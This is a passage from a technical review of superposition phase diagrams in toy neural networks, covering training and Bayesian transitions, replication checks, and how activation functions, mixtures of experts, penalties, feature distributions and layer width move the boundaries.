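The first term grows faster than the second, so as the number of samples increases, the posterior shifts from favouring simple arrangements, even those with high loss, to favouring arrangements with low loss. The formula predicts that the hexagon overtakes the pentagon at about 600 samples. Chen and colleagues checked this by drawing weights from the posterior at many sample sizes, with ten datasets for each, and saw the change between 600 and 700. Below 400 samples, their method of sorting the drawn weights into polygons became unreliable.

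This transition happens as the number of samples changes while the input distribution stays fixed, so its axis differs from the ones in a phase diagram. A posterior can also jump when the input distribution changes, which would correspond more closely to moving along a density axis, but they left that case aside.

Training transitions are jumps in the weights during a single run. Elhage and colleagues saw them in a large model with equal features that ended up as antipodal pairs. As features swapped places, the capacities of some jumped between values and the loss dropped suddenly. The researchers suspected that smooth-looking loss curves in larger models consist of many such small jumps. One possible explanation, based on McGrath's two minima, is that the jumps are moves from one minimum to another.

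To study such jumps, Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 samples and started close to a square, so that the runs would pass through solutions with high loss. They also started 400 runs from weights drawn from the posterior at 100 samples. In both experiments the loss stayed on one plateau and then dropped suddenly to the next, and the plateaus matched the losses of the polygons they had classified. As the loss dropped, the estimated learning coefficient rose.

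In one sequence of jumps, the features went from a square to a pentagon, then to a pentagon with a positive bias. The researchers never observed training go from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the hexagon is more probable at 1,000 samples. They thought this jump might have a low probability at each step. A run that stops at the pentagon with a positive bias has a loss 28 percent higher than the hexagon's. A phase diagram based on that run would show a dropped feature where the best model stores all six.

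They concluded that neither kind of transition has to accompany the other. A Bayesian transition can lack a training counterpart if the two arrangements are far apart or separated by a high barrier. They nevertheless conjectured that every training transition has a Bayesian transition between the same two arrangements. Their analysis supported this for most of the jumps they saw and was inconclusive for two.

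More recent work treats the toy model's training transition as a standard test case. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) uses six features in two dimensions at a sparsity of 0.999, with unequal importances, and reports a main transition at about step 250 of 20,000. Its estimate of the learning coefficient, a measure of complexity, fell by a factor of 3.3 across the transition, whereas Chen and colleagues' estimates rose. The two experiments differ in optimizer, importances and starting weights, so a rise in the learning coefficient may not be a general property of these transitions.

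### The same model at lower sparsity

Neubauer and Assis followed up on this work at less extreme sparsities. They kept six features and two dimensions but used features that are either 0 or 1, with at least one active on every input. At each of ten sparsities, they trained with 200 random seeds from each of two starting points, for a total of 4,000 runs of 20,000 epochs (passes through the training data). One starting point was a hexagon, the best solution for extremely sparse inputs. The other was a square with random noise added.

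The best arrangements they found have fewer corners as the inputs become denser, except at the lowest sparsity.

| Sparsity | Lowest-loss arrangements |
|---|---|
| 0.964 and above | Hexagon |
| 0.938 | Pentagon with one axis of symmetry |
| 0.892 | Pentagon and four-cornered shapes |
| 0.811 | Four-cornered shapes |
| 0.671 | Triangles and four-cornered shapes |
| 0.426 | Pentagons with all biases positive |

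At 0.892, the loss varied more among runs with the same shape than between the pentagon and the four-cornered shapes, so a boundary between them would be hard to place there even with hundreds of runs.

The starting point had a large effect on which solution training found. At sparsities of 0.964 and above, the hexagon is the best solution, but runs that started from a noisy square seldom found it. A few trial runs suggested that a larger step size would have found it more often. In some runs, square shapes persisted throughout training, which Neubauer and Assis called "sticky".

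They thought that the higher average loss of the randomly started runs came mainly from dead features, which have a short vector and a large negative bias. Such a feature gets stuck because its readout is below zero on every input, so the ReLU always outputs zero. A small change in the feature's weights or bias then doesn't change its own error, which leaves training with no signal to bring it back. Judged by length and overlap, a dead feature looks the same as one that the best solution drops.

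Their hexagon differs from the one in Chen and colleagues' table. Its vectors have length √2 and its biases are −1, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1 for an active feature and 1 − 1 = 0 for its neighbours, and the model makes no error when one feature is active. Neubauer and Assis describe it as the global minimum that the earlier work left unclassified because the loss isn't smooth at that point. This is true for their 0-or-1 features, but with values uniform on [0, 1], the same weights have a loss of 1/12, or 0.083, which is higher than the loss of either pentagon. Changing the distribution of values in a replication can therefore change which solution is best.

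Neubauer and Assis called their work "hardly complete" and do not plan to continue it. But training from two starting points, as they did, is a good test of a phase diagram produced by training, because it shows where the result depends on the starting point.

### Sharing where no feature had to share

A run can also stop too early without being stuck. In July 2026, Bal showed how this distorts a phase diagram, as the first step of an audit of methods for finding features. Bal trained ReLU output models with 20 hidden dimensions and equally important features, using three random seeds for each of 28 combinations of feature count (1, 2, 4 or 8 times the number of dimensions) and sparsity (0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 or 0.99).

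Bal sorted features by a score close to capacity. Features scoring above 0.9 counted as dedicated, and those scoring from 0.1 to 0.9 as shared. A feature scoring below 0.1 counted as dropped if its squared length was also below 0.1, and as diffusely shared otherwise.

With 20 features and 20 dimensions, every feature can have its own dimension, so the best model has zero loss at every sparsity. But in the first sweep, about 8 percent of features came out as shared at a sparsity of 0.95 and about 82 percent at 0.99. When Bal reran these settings with 8,000 training steps instead of 1,500, every feature came out as dedicated and the loss was about zero.

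This happened because rare features train slowly. At a sparsity of 0.99, a feature is active on one input in a hundred, so few training batches contain much information about its weights. Training for enough steps to fit dense inputs leaves the sparse end of the diagram unfinished. Theory predicts sharing in that same region, so an under-trained model can look like a successful replication.

In the cells with more features than dimensions, Bal reported these shares of dedicated features, averaged over the three seeds:

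| Sparsity | 40 features | 80 features | 160 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 to 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In Bal's results, models with more features per dimension need more sparsity before sharing dominates, although Bal writes in the caption that they need less. With 40 features, about three quarters count as shared at a sparsity of 0.3, while with 80 or 160 features none do until 0.6. In discussing the results, Bal also describes the transition as coming later at the higher ratios.

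The shares of 1.00 have a more serious problem. Capacities add up to at most 20, so no more than 22 features can have a capacity above 0.9. With 160 features, that is 14 percent of them. The reason for the discrepancy is in the formula for the score:

```
Bal's score = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²  =  capacity / ‖Wᵢ‖²
```

Dividing by the squared length leaves the score of a vector of length 1 unchanged but raises the score of a shorter one. In a model that stores 20 features and drops 140, all 160 can score 1 because the dropped features have tiny vectors. The same can happen in a model that stores 20 perpendicular mixtures of all the features, which is possible when the features are dense and equally important. Bal noticed that a negligible vector can score 1, but the sorting rule checks length only when the score is below 0.1.

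The best linear model gives every feature a score of 1, so the drop below 1.00 in the table still shows where the ReLU begins to change the solution. It doesn't show how many features have their own dimension.

The same correction applies to the 160 features that all scored about 0.08 in the runs at a sparsity of 0.99, Bal's case of diffuse sharing. Multiplying the score by the features' mean squared length gives a capacity of about 0.11, close to the maximum of 0.125. Ordinary capacity would have put them just inside Bal's shared category.

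The formula may also have contributed to the false sharing in the first sweep. A feature that is perpendicular to all others but has a squared length of 1.2 scores 0.83 and counts as shared, so some of the 82 percent may have been vectors that were too long rather than overlapping. Either way, the models had not finished training, since longer training fixed them.

More training steps will not remove every case of unnecessary sharing. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with at least as many neurons as features, so each feature could have its own neuron. Random starting weights can bring several features close to the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activations can then keep them there.

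### What a replication must check

For two features, researchers can compare a diagram from trained networks with an exact loss. With 40 or 400 features, nobody has calculated the best solution in general, so experiments need their own checks, and the failures above suggest five.

1. Include models with as many dimensions as features at every sparsity. The best solution is known and its loss is zero, so any sharing or dropping there is a training failure.
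2. Increase the number of steps until the classification stops changing, starting with the sparsest cells. For comparison, Guo and colleagues trained their models for 30,000 steps, 20 times as many as Bal's first sweep.
3. Near a boundary, start some runs from the arrangement on each side of it as well as from random weights. If one of these runs ends with a lower loss than every random start, the random starts missed the best solution.
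4. Record the loss and the arrangement of every run, including the signs of the overlaps. The losses of the worse runs can show whether two curves cross.
5. Add up the capacities. If they come to more than the number of dimensions, the formula is wrong.

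## How the diagram changes with the model and the data

A phase diagram that passes these checks still describes only one kind of network trained on one kind of data. Even a small choice can move its boundaries. Giving a dropped feature its best bias, for example, moved the boundary at V = 0.5 from a density of 2/3 to 4/9. Changes to the activation function, the architecture, the loss or the inputs can remove a region.

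### The activation function and the task

Scherlis and colleagues compared two kinds of network on six features, varying the importance of one feature. The reconstruction network estimates every feature, like the ReLU output model. The computing network adds everything up into a single number, like their quadratic network. In each, they tried squaring, ReLU and GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models) as activation functions. The computing network's target changed with the activation function, so a GeLU network had to learn a sum of GeLUs. The networks had either three or five dimensions in which to represent the six features.

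The computing network's diagram had the same overall shape in all cases. As the extra feature became more important, its capacity rose from 0 to 1, in a jump with dense inputs and steadily with sparse ones. The pattern derived for squaring therefore also holds, at least roughly, for ReLU and GeLU.

In the reconstruction network, the extra feature's capacity stayed close to 1/2 over a large region, presumably because the features formed antipodal pairs. The region in which the feature shared a dimension was also wider than in the computing network. Antipodal pairs can make neurons easier to interpret, because some rotation of the hidden layer puts both features of a pair, and no others, on one neuron. In the computing network, a shared feature affects many neurons under any rotation of the layer.

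With six features in three dimensions, the reconstruction network kept the extra feature in a shared direction even when that feature was orders of magnitude more important than any other. This did not happen with five dimensions or in the computing network. The loss formulas for the ReLU output model may explain why.

With five dimensions, the network can store all six features using only one antipodal pair. As with three features in two dimensions, the loss is lowest when the two least important features form the pair, so the extra feature gets its own dimension as soon as it matters more than the others.

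With three dimensions, six rare features can form three antipodal pairs. Giving the extra feature its own dimension leaves two for the other five, whose best arrangement is a pentagon. Even when only one feature is active, a pentagon produces about 4.7 percent of the error from outputting zero. This adds about 0.08p to the loss over the five features, while leaving the extra feature in its pair adds about Vp²/6. A dedicated dimension is therefore better only when V is above roughly 0.5/p, which is 50 at a density of 0.01 and 500 at 0.001.

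In Bal's audit too, the sparsity at which sharing began to dominate depended on the number of features per dimension.

Sachan's early replication note reported that the diagrams look quite different with other activation functions, which fits these results if he meant the positions and widths of the regions. He added that some activation functions seem to induce more sharing than others. In an antipodal pair with vectors of length 1 and zero bias, an active feature with value 1 gives its partner a readout of −1 before the activation function. ReLU turns this into 0. GeLU turns it into −0.16, which leaves a small error on every input with one active feature. Squaring turns it into 1, so both features get the same output whichever one is active.

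Scherlis and colleagues do not state which input distribution they used for these runs. Their theory assumes features that average zero, while the ReLU output model normally has features between 0 and 1. If the two networks had different input distributions, some of the contrast between the plateau and the steady rise could come from the data.

### Dividing the network into experts

A mixture-of-experts model consists of several small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each input to only some of them. Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that such models would have less superposition. Sharing dimensions is useful because a dedicated dimension would go unused on most inputs, and routing already avoids some of that waste by running only part of the network.

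Chaudhari and colleagues tested the prediction with experts that are each a ReLU output model with its own weights and biases. The router scores each expert with a linear function of the input, and the expert with the highest score handles the input. They drew phase diagrams for two features in one dimension, three in one and three in two, counting only the dimensions of a single expert. They varied the number of experts from one to the number of features.

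With more experts, the transitions looked more gradual than the sharp ones in the undivided models. In each case, one expert specialised in the most important feature. With two features and one dimension, the undivided model drops the less important feature when inputs are dense, while the model with two experts keeps it much more often.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose that biases are zero, that expert 1 stores only the first feature and that expert 2 stores only the extra one. Inputs with one active feature go to the right expert and have no error. When both are active, the router compares x₁ with √V·x₂ and gives up the feature whose error counts for less. For V up to 1, the loss is

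```
p² (V/3 − V^(3/2)/6)
```

At every density, this loss is below Vp/3, the loss from dropping the extra feature without a bias. At V = 0.5 and p = 0.6, this loss is 0.039. The undivided model's loss is 0.055 if it drops the feature and gives it the best bias, and 0.090 if it uses the antipodal pair with zero biases.

The advantage depends on having enough dimensions in total. With three features and one dimension per expert, the two more important features shared each expert's dimension, leaving no room for the least important one. With two dimensions per expert, the least important feature's vector grew longer as the number of experts rose from one to three.

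Two experts with one dimension each have twice as many dimensions in total as the undivided model in the same diagram, although each input passes through only one expert. Chaudhari and colleagues also compared divided and undivided models that each had 20 dimensions in total, using 100 equally important features. The divided models stored fewer features per dimension, as predicted, but the undivided model had a lower loss at every sparsity. The gap narrowed as the number of experts increased.

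The evidence that the transitions become gradual is weaker. Several diagrams for two experts have a band, at densities from about 0.3 to 0.52, in which dropped, shared and dedicated outcomes are mixed. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that the solutions have similar losses in this band. The numbering of the experts may also contribute. Swapping two experts leaves the loss unchanged, so unless the numbering follows a consistent rule, a map of "expert 2" can show different roles in neighbouring cells.

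Training is also less reliable with experts. Three models with two features and three experts, identical except for their starting weights, ended with losses of 0.08, 0.04 and 0.025. The worst sent every input to one expert, and the best used all three. The paper is inconsistent about whether it used a load-balancing penalty, which discourages spreading inputs unevenly over the experts. Its description of the phase diagrams includes one, but according to its list of limitations there was none. Such a penalty could move the boundaries in the diagrams.

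### Penalties on weights and activations

Training often includes an L2 penalty, which adds the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a constant λ, to the loss. *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* applies one to the model with two features, one dimension and no biases. With weights fixed at 0, 1 or −1, and the squared errors summed over both features as in the post's code, the losses are

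```
store neither feature     p (1 + V) / 3
store only the first      V p / 3 + λ
store only the extra      p / 3 + λ
antipodal pair            p² (1 + V) / 6 + 2λ
```

The shared region shrinks because the penalty applies to both of the pair's non-zero weights. A fourth region also appears, in which the model drops both features.

The shared region loses ground on both sides. At V = 1, the pair is better than storing one feature only if

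```
p (1 − p) > 3λ
```

With λ = 0.05, this holds for densities between 0.18 and 0.82. Above 0.82, collisions add too much loss. Below 0.18, a second feature occurs too rarely to justify another weight, and below 0.15 even one feature isn't worth storing. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, the shared region disappears when λ exceeds 1/12, or about 0.083. At that strength it is also gone for every other V. In the post's diagrams, which vary λ from 0 to 0.1, sharing likewise occupies a patch in the middle at low λ and gives way to storing one feature or none as λ grows.

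Fixing the weights hides a change in the kind of transition. If the length of a single stored feature's vector can vary, its best squared length is

```
‖W‖² = 1 − 3λ / (2p)
```

for a feature of importance 1. The vector therefore shrinks gradually and reaches zero at p = 1.5λ, which is 0.075 when λ = 0.05. This is half the density at which the calculation with fixed weights drops the feature, and there is no jump. The post found only a rough match between its trained and calculated diagrams, and gradual shrinkage is another reason to expect a mismatch.

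Elhage and colleagues report that a different penalty, on the absolute values of the hidden activations, easily removes superposition from their toy models but raises the loss. They describe it as removing features below some importance threshold. In the two-feature model, storing a rare feature along one neuron adds λp/2 to the penalty, because the average value of an active feature is 1/2, and lowers the loss by Vp/3. The density p cancels, so the model stores the feature if V is above 1.5λ. A weight penalty instead removes rare features first, because the penalty on a feature's weights is the same however rarely the feature occurs.

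### How often features occur together

The standard diagram has one density for both features and assumes that they are independent. Dropping these assumptions shows what the density axis measures. Let p₁ be the first feature's density, p₂ the extra feature's density, and c the probability that both are active. With zero biases and V below 1, the two competing losses are

```
drop the extra feature    V p₂ / 3
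antipodal pair            c (1 + V) / 6
```

They are equal when

```
c / p₂ = 2V / (1 + V)
```

The left side is the probability that the first feature is active, given that the extra one is. If the features are independent, this equals p₁, the first feature's density. The extra feature's own density doesn't affect the boundary, because making that feature ten times rarer reduces both the benefit of storing it and the number of collisions by a factor of ten.

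If two features never occur together, representing them as an opposite pair in one dimension causes no error, so it is the best option at every density and importance. Elhage and colleagues found that trained models tend to place such features in opposite directions.

If the features are always active together, the left side is 1 and the pair never has the lowest loss. Storing their mixture, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, gives a loss of (1 + V)p/24, which is lower than the loss from dropping either feature when V is between 1/7 and 7, whatever the density. Elhage and colleagues trained models with two dimensions on three such pairs of features. When the inputs were very sparse, the six features formed a hexagon with the members of each pair next to each other. As the inputs became denser, the members of each pair gradually merged into one direction.

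### When some features are rarer than others

Larger arrangements lack the cancellation of the antipodal pair. In a pentagon, a feature that is active alone can cause errors in its neighbours' readouts, and they can cause errors in its readout. Adding a rare feature therefore adds error in proportion to the other features' densities, while the benefit depends only on its own density. This is why the pentagon collapsed into two pairs when one feature became rare enough.

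*Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models* (Jain, 2024) trained ReLU output models with five features of different densities and two dimensions. It tested four ways of combining density with importance, using eight random seeds for each. The most any model stored was four features, which would fit as two antipodal pairs, and many stored about three.

Jain then trained models with 80 features and 20 dimensions and reported the overall norm of W. The square of this norm approximates the number of stored features if the reported figures are not already squared. They probably aren't, because if they were, the models would have stored fewer than eight features in 20 dimensions.

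| Density and importance | Norm of W | Square of the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Same density for all features | 7.55 | 57 |
| More important features are denser | 4.98 | 25 |
| More important features are rarer | 6.60 | 44 |
| Random densities | 5.75 | 33 |
| Equal importance, unequal densities | 6.43 | 41 |

The order makes sense for rare features, because dropping one adds a loss proportional to its importance times its density. When the important features are also the dense ones, a few features dominate the loss, and the model gives them dimensions of their own. When the important features are the rare ones, the differences in importance and density partly cancel, and Jain found that every stored feature shared its dimension. Jain also concluded that equal densities probably always allow more features than unequal ones. The experiment does not establish this, because Jain doesn't say whether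 the average density was the same in all the models.

Jain was surprised that the models dropped the densest features when all features had equal importance. One reader suggested that dense features take up so much space that it is better to store several rarer ones. Another suggested that the bias can stand in for a feature that is present on nearly every input. Jain found the second explanation incomplete, since the models with unequal importances did not behave this way.

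The two explanations work together in a small example. Take three equally important features and one dimension. One feature is always active, and the other two each have a density of 0.3. With the best bias, dropping the always-active feature adds a loss of 1/3 − 1/4 = 0.083, and dropping either of the others adds 0.078. The options are then as follows:

- Store the always-active feature and drop the other two, for a loss of 0.155.
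- Drop the always-active feature and store the other two as an antipodal pair, for a loss of 0.083 + 0.030 = 0.113.

So dropping the densest feature can be the better choice, even though it adds the most loss of the three. This happens only if the feature is dense enough for its bias to offset much of the loss from dropping it. When all features are rare, the bias barely helps and the order reverses. In the much wider models of Guo and colleagues, where feature frequencies followed a power law, the more frequent features were more likely to be stored.

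### The distribution of a feature's values

When a feature in the ReLU output model is active, its value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues called this choice arbitrary and thought an exponential or power-law distribution would also be natural. Guo and colleagues used the range from 0 to 2. This doesn't change which solution is best, because doubling the inputs and the biases together multiplies every loss by four.

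Changing the shape of the distribution does matter. When both members of an antipodal pair are active, each readout is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The position of the boundary therefore depends on the ratio

```
r = average of min(x₁, x₂)²  /  average of x²
```

where both averages are over active values. For two independent features of the same density, and with zero biases, the pair beats dropping the extra feature when p is below V/((1 + V)r). For V = 0.5 and V = 0.1, the boundaries are as follows. The last two columns give a dropped feature its best bias and leave the pair's biases at zero.

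| Value when active | r | V = 0.5, no bias | V = 0.5, with bias | V = 0.1, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Exponential | 1/4 | Shares at every density | 0.80 | 0.31 |

The shared region grows as the distribution of active values gets a heavier tail. With an exponential distribution, most of the average square comes from occasional large values, and when two features collide, the smaller value is usually small. This effect can be stronger with a power law. If active values start at 1 and exceed t with probability t^(−α), then r = (α − 2)/(α − 1). This is 1/3 at α = 2.5 and approaches zero as α approaches 2, where collisions add almost no loss compared with dropping a feature.

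These boundaries come from comparing fixed weights, and a trained model can do somewhat better by adjusting lengths and biases. The direction of the change agrees with the kurtosis theory, in which heavier tails also favour sharing. The diagram depends on the distribution of feature values as well as density, so two experiments at the same density can fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

### Negative values

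The antipodal pair relies on features never being negative. It uses the positive half of one dimension for the first feature and the negative half for the other. If x₁ is −0.6 and x₂ is 0, the hidden value is −0.6, the same as if x₁ were 0 and x₂ were 0.6. The model then wrongly outputs 0 for the first feature and 0.6 for the second.

Suppose active values are uniform on [−1, 1]. The pair still reads positive values correctly when one feature is active, but the errors on negative values cancel the benefit. Averaged over all inputs, its loss is

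```
p (1 + V) / 3
```

at every density, which is exactly the loss of a model that always outputs zero. Storing only the first feature gives a loss of p/6 + Vp/3, because a ReLU can't output negative numbers and so misses half of the feature's values. That is always lower than the pair's loss. Among the three candidate solutions for two features in one dimension, the shared region therefore disappears, however sparse the inputs are.

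Features can share dimensions in other networks even when inputs are signed. In the quadratic model, features average zero, and the loss is the same whether two feature vectors point in the same direction or in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to output the absolute value of each input, with inputs uniform on [−1, 1] when active. This network has a ReLU on both its hidden neurons and its output, and separate weights for reading inputs and writing outputs.

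If features don't share neurons, a network needs two neurons to compute each feature's absolute value, one for ReLU(x) and one for ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, the trained network found this solution. With 100 features of decreasing importance, 40 neurons can handle only 20 features this way. Each neuron in that network represented a single feature when inputs were dense, but features shared neurons when inputs were sufficiently sparse.

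Some of that sharing took a form that the tied readout cannot produce. A neuron can read two features with weights 2 and −1/2 and write to their outputs with weights 1/2 and 2. If the first feature is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, and it correctly adds 1 to the first output but wrongly adds 4 to the second. If the second feature is −1, the activation is 1/2, and the neuron correctly adds 1 to the second output but wrongly adds 1/4 to the first. Almost all the interference therefore falls on the second output. Another neuron lowers that output whenever the first feature is active, and the output's ReLU sets the resulting negative value to zero.

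### Overlapping features without a ReLU

A linear model reconstructing independent features gains nothing by storing more than m of them. This depends on the loss as well as on the missing ReLU, because the loss penalizes the errors a linear model makes on inactive features. With a loss that ignores those errors, a linear model can overlap its features as much as a nonlinear one.

Suppose each input has one target feature and the loss counts only the error on that feature. Take 100 features in two dimensions, represented by unit vectors spread evenly around a circle. If only the target is active, its readout is exactly right, so the loss is zero even if every other output is wrong. If other features are also weakly active, they add noise to the target's readout, and spreading the directions out reduces that noise.

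Such a model also passes a simple test of whether it has kept the features apart, because when one feature is active, that feature has the largest output of the 100. The outputs of its neighbours, 3.6 degrees away, are only 0.2 percent smaller.

These toy models refute the general claim that features can overlap usefully only if a network applies a nonlinear function to each output, but not the result for linear reconstruction. When a single feature is active with value x, the 99 false outputs of the circular model have a total squared error of 49x². Under the usual loss, that is 49 times the error of a model that outputs zero for everything, which is x².

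The nonlinear step has moved from the network to the loss, which selects the one output that counts. Picking the largest output is also nonlinear. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best linear decoder recovers at most 2 percent of a feature's variance on average from two dimensions. The model would fail the recovery test that Shi and colleagues use, which relies on linear decoders, for almost every feature.

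In a larger network, the penalty for overlap depends on how much false outputs affect later layers and the loss. Language models train on a loss that depends on the probability of the correct next word. Because the probabilities add up to 1, a high false output for a wrong word lowers the probability of the right one and so raises the loss. If later layers can discard small false outputs, this penalty falls but does not vanish.

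### Effects on the boundaries

| Choice | Effect on the boundaries | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing features or computing a number | Reconstruction has a wide plateau at capacity 1/2; computing has a narrower shared region and a steady rise | One preprint with trained models; input distribution not stated |
| Squaring, ReLU or GeLU | Same general shape in the computing network; positions and widths differ | The same preprint, and a short replication note |
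| Six features in three dimensions instead of five | A far more important feature can still share a dimension in reconstruction | The same preprint; the loss formulas suggest why |
| More experts | Transitions look more gradual; the model keeps unimportant features more often if there is room | One preprint; small models and some unstable training |
| Weight penalty | Shared region shrinks and then disappears; the model drops both features when inputs are very sparse | A single blog experiment, supported by calculation |
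| Penalty on activations | Removes features below an importance threshold | A remark in the 2022 paper, without a diagram |
| Features that occur together | Replaces antipodal pairs with mixtures | Trained models in the 2022 paper, supported by calculation |
| Unequal densities | Fewer stored features; the densest can be the ones dropped | A single blog experiment; calculation shows that it can be optimal |
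| Heavier-tailed values | Shared region grows | Calculation with fixed weights |
| Signed values | Antipodal pairs stop being useful in the ReLU output model | Calculation with fixed weights |
| Loss on the active feature only | Linear models can overlap features | Calculation; does not apply to the usual reconstruction loss |

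## Wide layers with many features

Most of the diagrams so far describe a few features in a few dimensions, where one can list the plausible arrangements. With thousands of features this is no longer possible, but each stored feature then overlaps slightly with thousands of others, so the interference it receives is a sum of many small terms and can be treated as random noise. Guo and colleagues used this to study the ReLU output model at widths from 10 to 16,384. They gave every feature the same importance, so their diagrams have the width m on the axis where the diagrams of smaller models have V.

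### Ten thousand identical features

Their main experiment has n = 10,000 features, each active with probability p = 0.005 independently of the rest. An input therefore has Ē = np = 50 active features on average. Active values are uniform between 0 and 2. Every vector starts training with length 1 in a random direction.

At small widths, the trained vectors fell into two groups. The vectors of stored features had nearly equal lengths of order 1, and the rest had shrunk to almost nothing. The biases split the same way. Nothing in the data distinguishes the features in one group from those in the other. As the width grew, the model stored more features until no near-zero vectors remained. Guo and colleagues define the critical width m* as the smallest width at which the lengths form a single group. With 50 active features on average, they count models of width 350 and above as storing every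 feature.

Extending training from 30,000 to 50,000 steps changed nothing, and in the settings repeated with ten random seeds, the results differed too little to see in a plot. The dropped features' biases usually ended up negative, although the best bias is the feature's average value, 0.005. The extra loss is negligible, but these features are stuck in the same way as the dead features in Neubauer and Assis's runs, so a feature that dies early might stay dropped when the best model would store it. The main evidence against this is that a calculation of the best split, which involves no training, gives close to the same number of stored features and the same loss.

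### Why no feature keeps a dimension to itself

At every width m, the models stored more than m features. The antipodal-pair argument from the first section rules out storing only m features when features are rare. In this experiment, at p = 0.005, pairing a dropped feature with a dedicated one removes about 200 times as much loss as the collisions add.

The same step works for any dedicated feature as long as some equally important feature is still dropped. So in the best solution for identical rare features, no feature has its own dimension while another is dropped. When features differ in importance, some can have their own dimension while others are dropped. By the formula p = 4V/(2 + 5V), a feature at this density should keep its own dimension only if every dropped feature is less than about 1/400 as important.

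Guo and colleagues reach the same conclusion for arrangements that spread the extra interference over the whole layer. Storing a few more than m features removes a loss proportional to p for each extra feature and adds a loss proportional to p².

### The loss from dropping a feature and from storing it

A dropped feature with its best bias adds a loss of

```
loss if dropped = (4/3) p − p²
```

which is four times the earlier p/3 − p²/4, because the active values are twice as large. The width does not appear in it.

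The loss from a stored feature comes from crosstalk, the total interference from the other active features. Suppose the model stores r features with vectors of equal length. Guo and colleagues treat the crosstalk on each readout as a Gaussian random variable with mean zero and

```
variance = (active stored features) × (4/3) × (r − m) / (m (r − 1))
```

The 4/3 is the average square of an active value. The last factor is the smallest possible average squared overlap between two directions. It equals the first section's bound on total overlap, r(r − m)/m, divided by the number of ordered pairs, r(r − 1). When r is much larger than m, the factor is close to 1/m, which is also the value for directions chosen at random, so they call their method the partial random projection approximation. In a variant that forces all vectors to have the same length, the measured average squared overlap between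 trained directions matched this minimum in every setting they tested.

The model removes most crosstalk with a negative bias. With 50 active features out of 10,000, there are 199 inactive features for every active one, so most of the potential error comes from inactive features that appear slightly active. In the limit of many features and small crosstalk, the best bias is √(2 ln(n/Ē)) standard deviations below zero, which is about 3.3 here.

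This bias also lowers the readout of active features. Lengthening the vectors compensates on average, but it leaves weakly active features reading too low and strongly active ones too high. With values uniform on [0, 2], a quarter of the squared shift remains as error. Multiplying the pieces together gives

```
loss if stored ≈ (2/3) p · (r/n) · Ē log(n/Ē) / m
```

This loss falls as the layer gets wider and rises with the number of active features. It also rises with r, because every stored feature adds crosstalk to the others.

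### The critical width

The average loss over all features is

```
L = (r/n) · (loss if stored) + (1 − r/n) · (4/3) p
```

where the small p² term is left out. Since the loss of a stored feature is itself proportional to r/n, L is quadratic in r/n, and its minimum is at

```
r/n = m / (Ē log(n/Ē))
```

as long as this is at most 1. A layer of width 100 should therefore store about 38 percent of the features. The fraction reaches 1 at

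```
m* = Ē log(n/Ē) = 50 × log 200 ≈ 265
```

Setting the loss from storing a feature equal to the loss from dropping it would give half this width, because it leaves out the crosstalk that each new feature adds to those already stored. That crosstalk raises the total loss by the same amount again.

The main text of the paper gives only the scaling Ē log(n/Ē), with a constant of order one. For values uniform on [0, 2], the appendix's formula makes the constant exactly 1, but this value is unreliable because the derivation assumes that the shift caused by the bias is small compared with the active values. At the predicted critical width m*, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of 0.50 and the shift is 1.6, while an active feature averages 1. The shift at m* does not depend on n or Ē, so adding more features does not make it small.

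The constant also changes in the wrong direction with the spread of the active values. According to the formula, the critical width should fall to zero as the values become identical, but in the experiments it rose. Guo and colleagues point out this failure and find that minimising their approximation numerically, without assuming small crosstalk, gives the right trend. The trend also agrees with the fixed-weight calculations for two features, in which on/off features share a dimension over a smaller range of densities than features with spread-out values.

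The scaling is better supported than the constant. For models trained over a range of Ē, the transition points lined up when each width was divided by Ē log(n/Ē). Setting the constant to 1 gives a sense of the sizes involved.

| Features n | Average active Ē | Critical width | Features per dimension there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 69 | 145 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 265 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 461 | 22 |
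| 100,000 | 50 | 380 | 263 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 495 | 2,020 |

If the number of active features Ē stays at 50, a hundredfold increase in the number of features n requires less than twice the width. If the density p stays fixed instead, Ē grows with n, and the critical width is a fixed fraction of n, 2.65 percent at p = 0.005.

### The loss on each side

Substituting the best r back into the average loss gives

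```
below m*     L ≈ (4/3) p · (1 − m / (2m*))
above m*     L ≈ (4/3) p · m* / (2m)
```

Well below the critical width, nearly all of the loss comes from dropped features. The loss is then proportional to the number of active features and depends only weakly on the width. Increasing the width from 50 to 100 dimensions lowers the loss by about 10 percent. Above the critical width, doubling the width halves the loss, and the loss grows roughly with the square of Ē. The trained models followed both patterns.

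The predicted loss above m* was slightly too high. To find out why, Guo and colleagues measured the overlaps in trained models and rebuilt the crosstalk distribution from them. Its variance was as small as the bound allows, so training could reduce the loss further only by changing the distribution's shape. Training had given the crosstalk a lighter positive tail than a Gaussian, which lowers the loss because only the positive tail can exceed the bias on an inactive feature. The effect shrinks as m becomes small compared with n.

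The formulas also imply that the model reads its features poorly near the transition. At the critical width m*, the average loss is half the loss from dropping everything, so a stored feature has an R² of only about 1/2. The model's own readout passes the recovery test in Shi and colleagues' survey, with a tolerance of 0.1, only at about five times m*, or roughly 1,300 dimensions in this experiment. Between these two widths, every feature has a vector of ordinary length, but the model reads none of them accurately.

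### Why identical features split and the total does not jump

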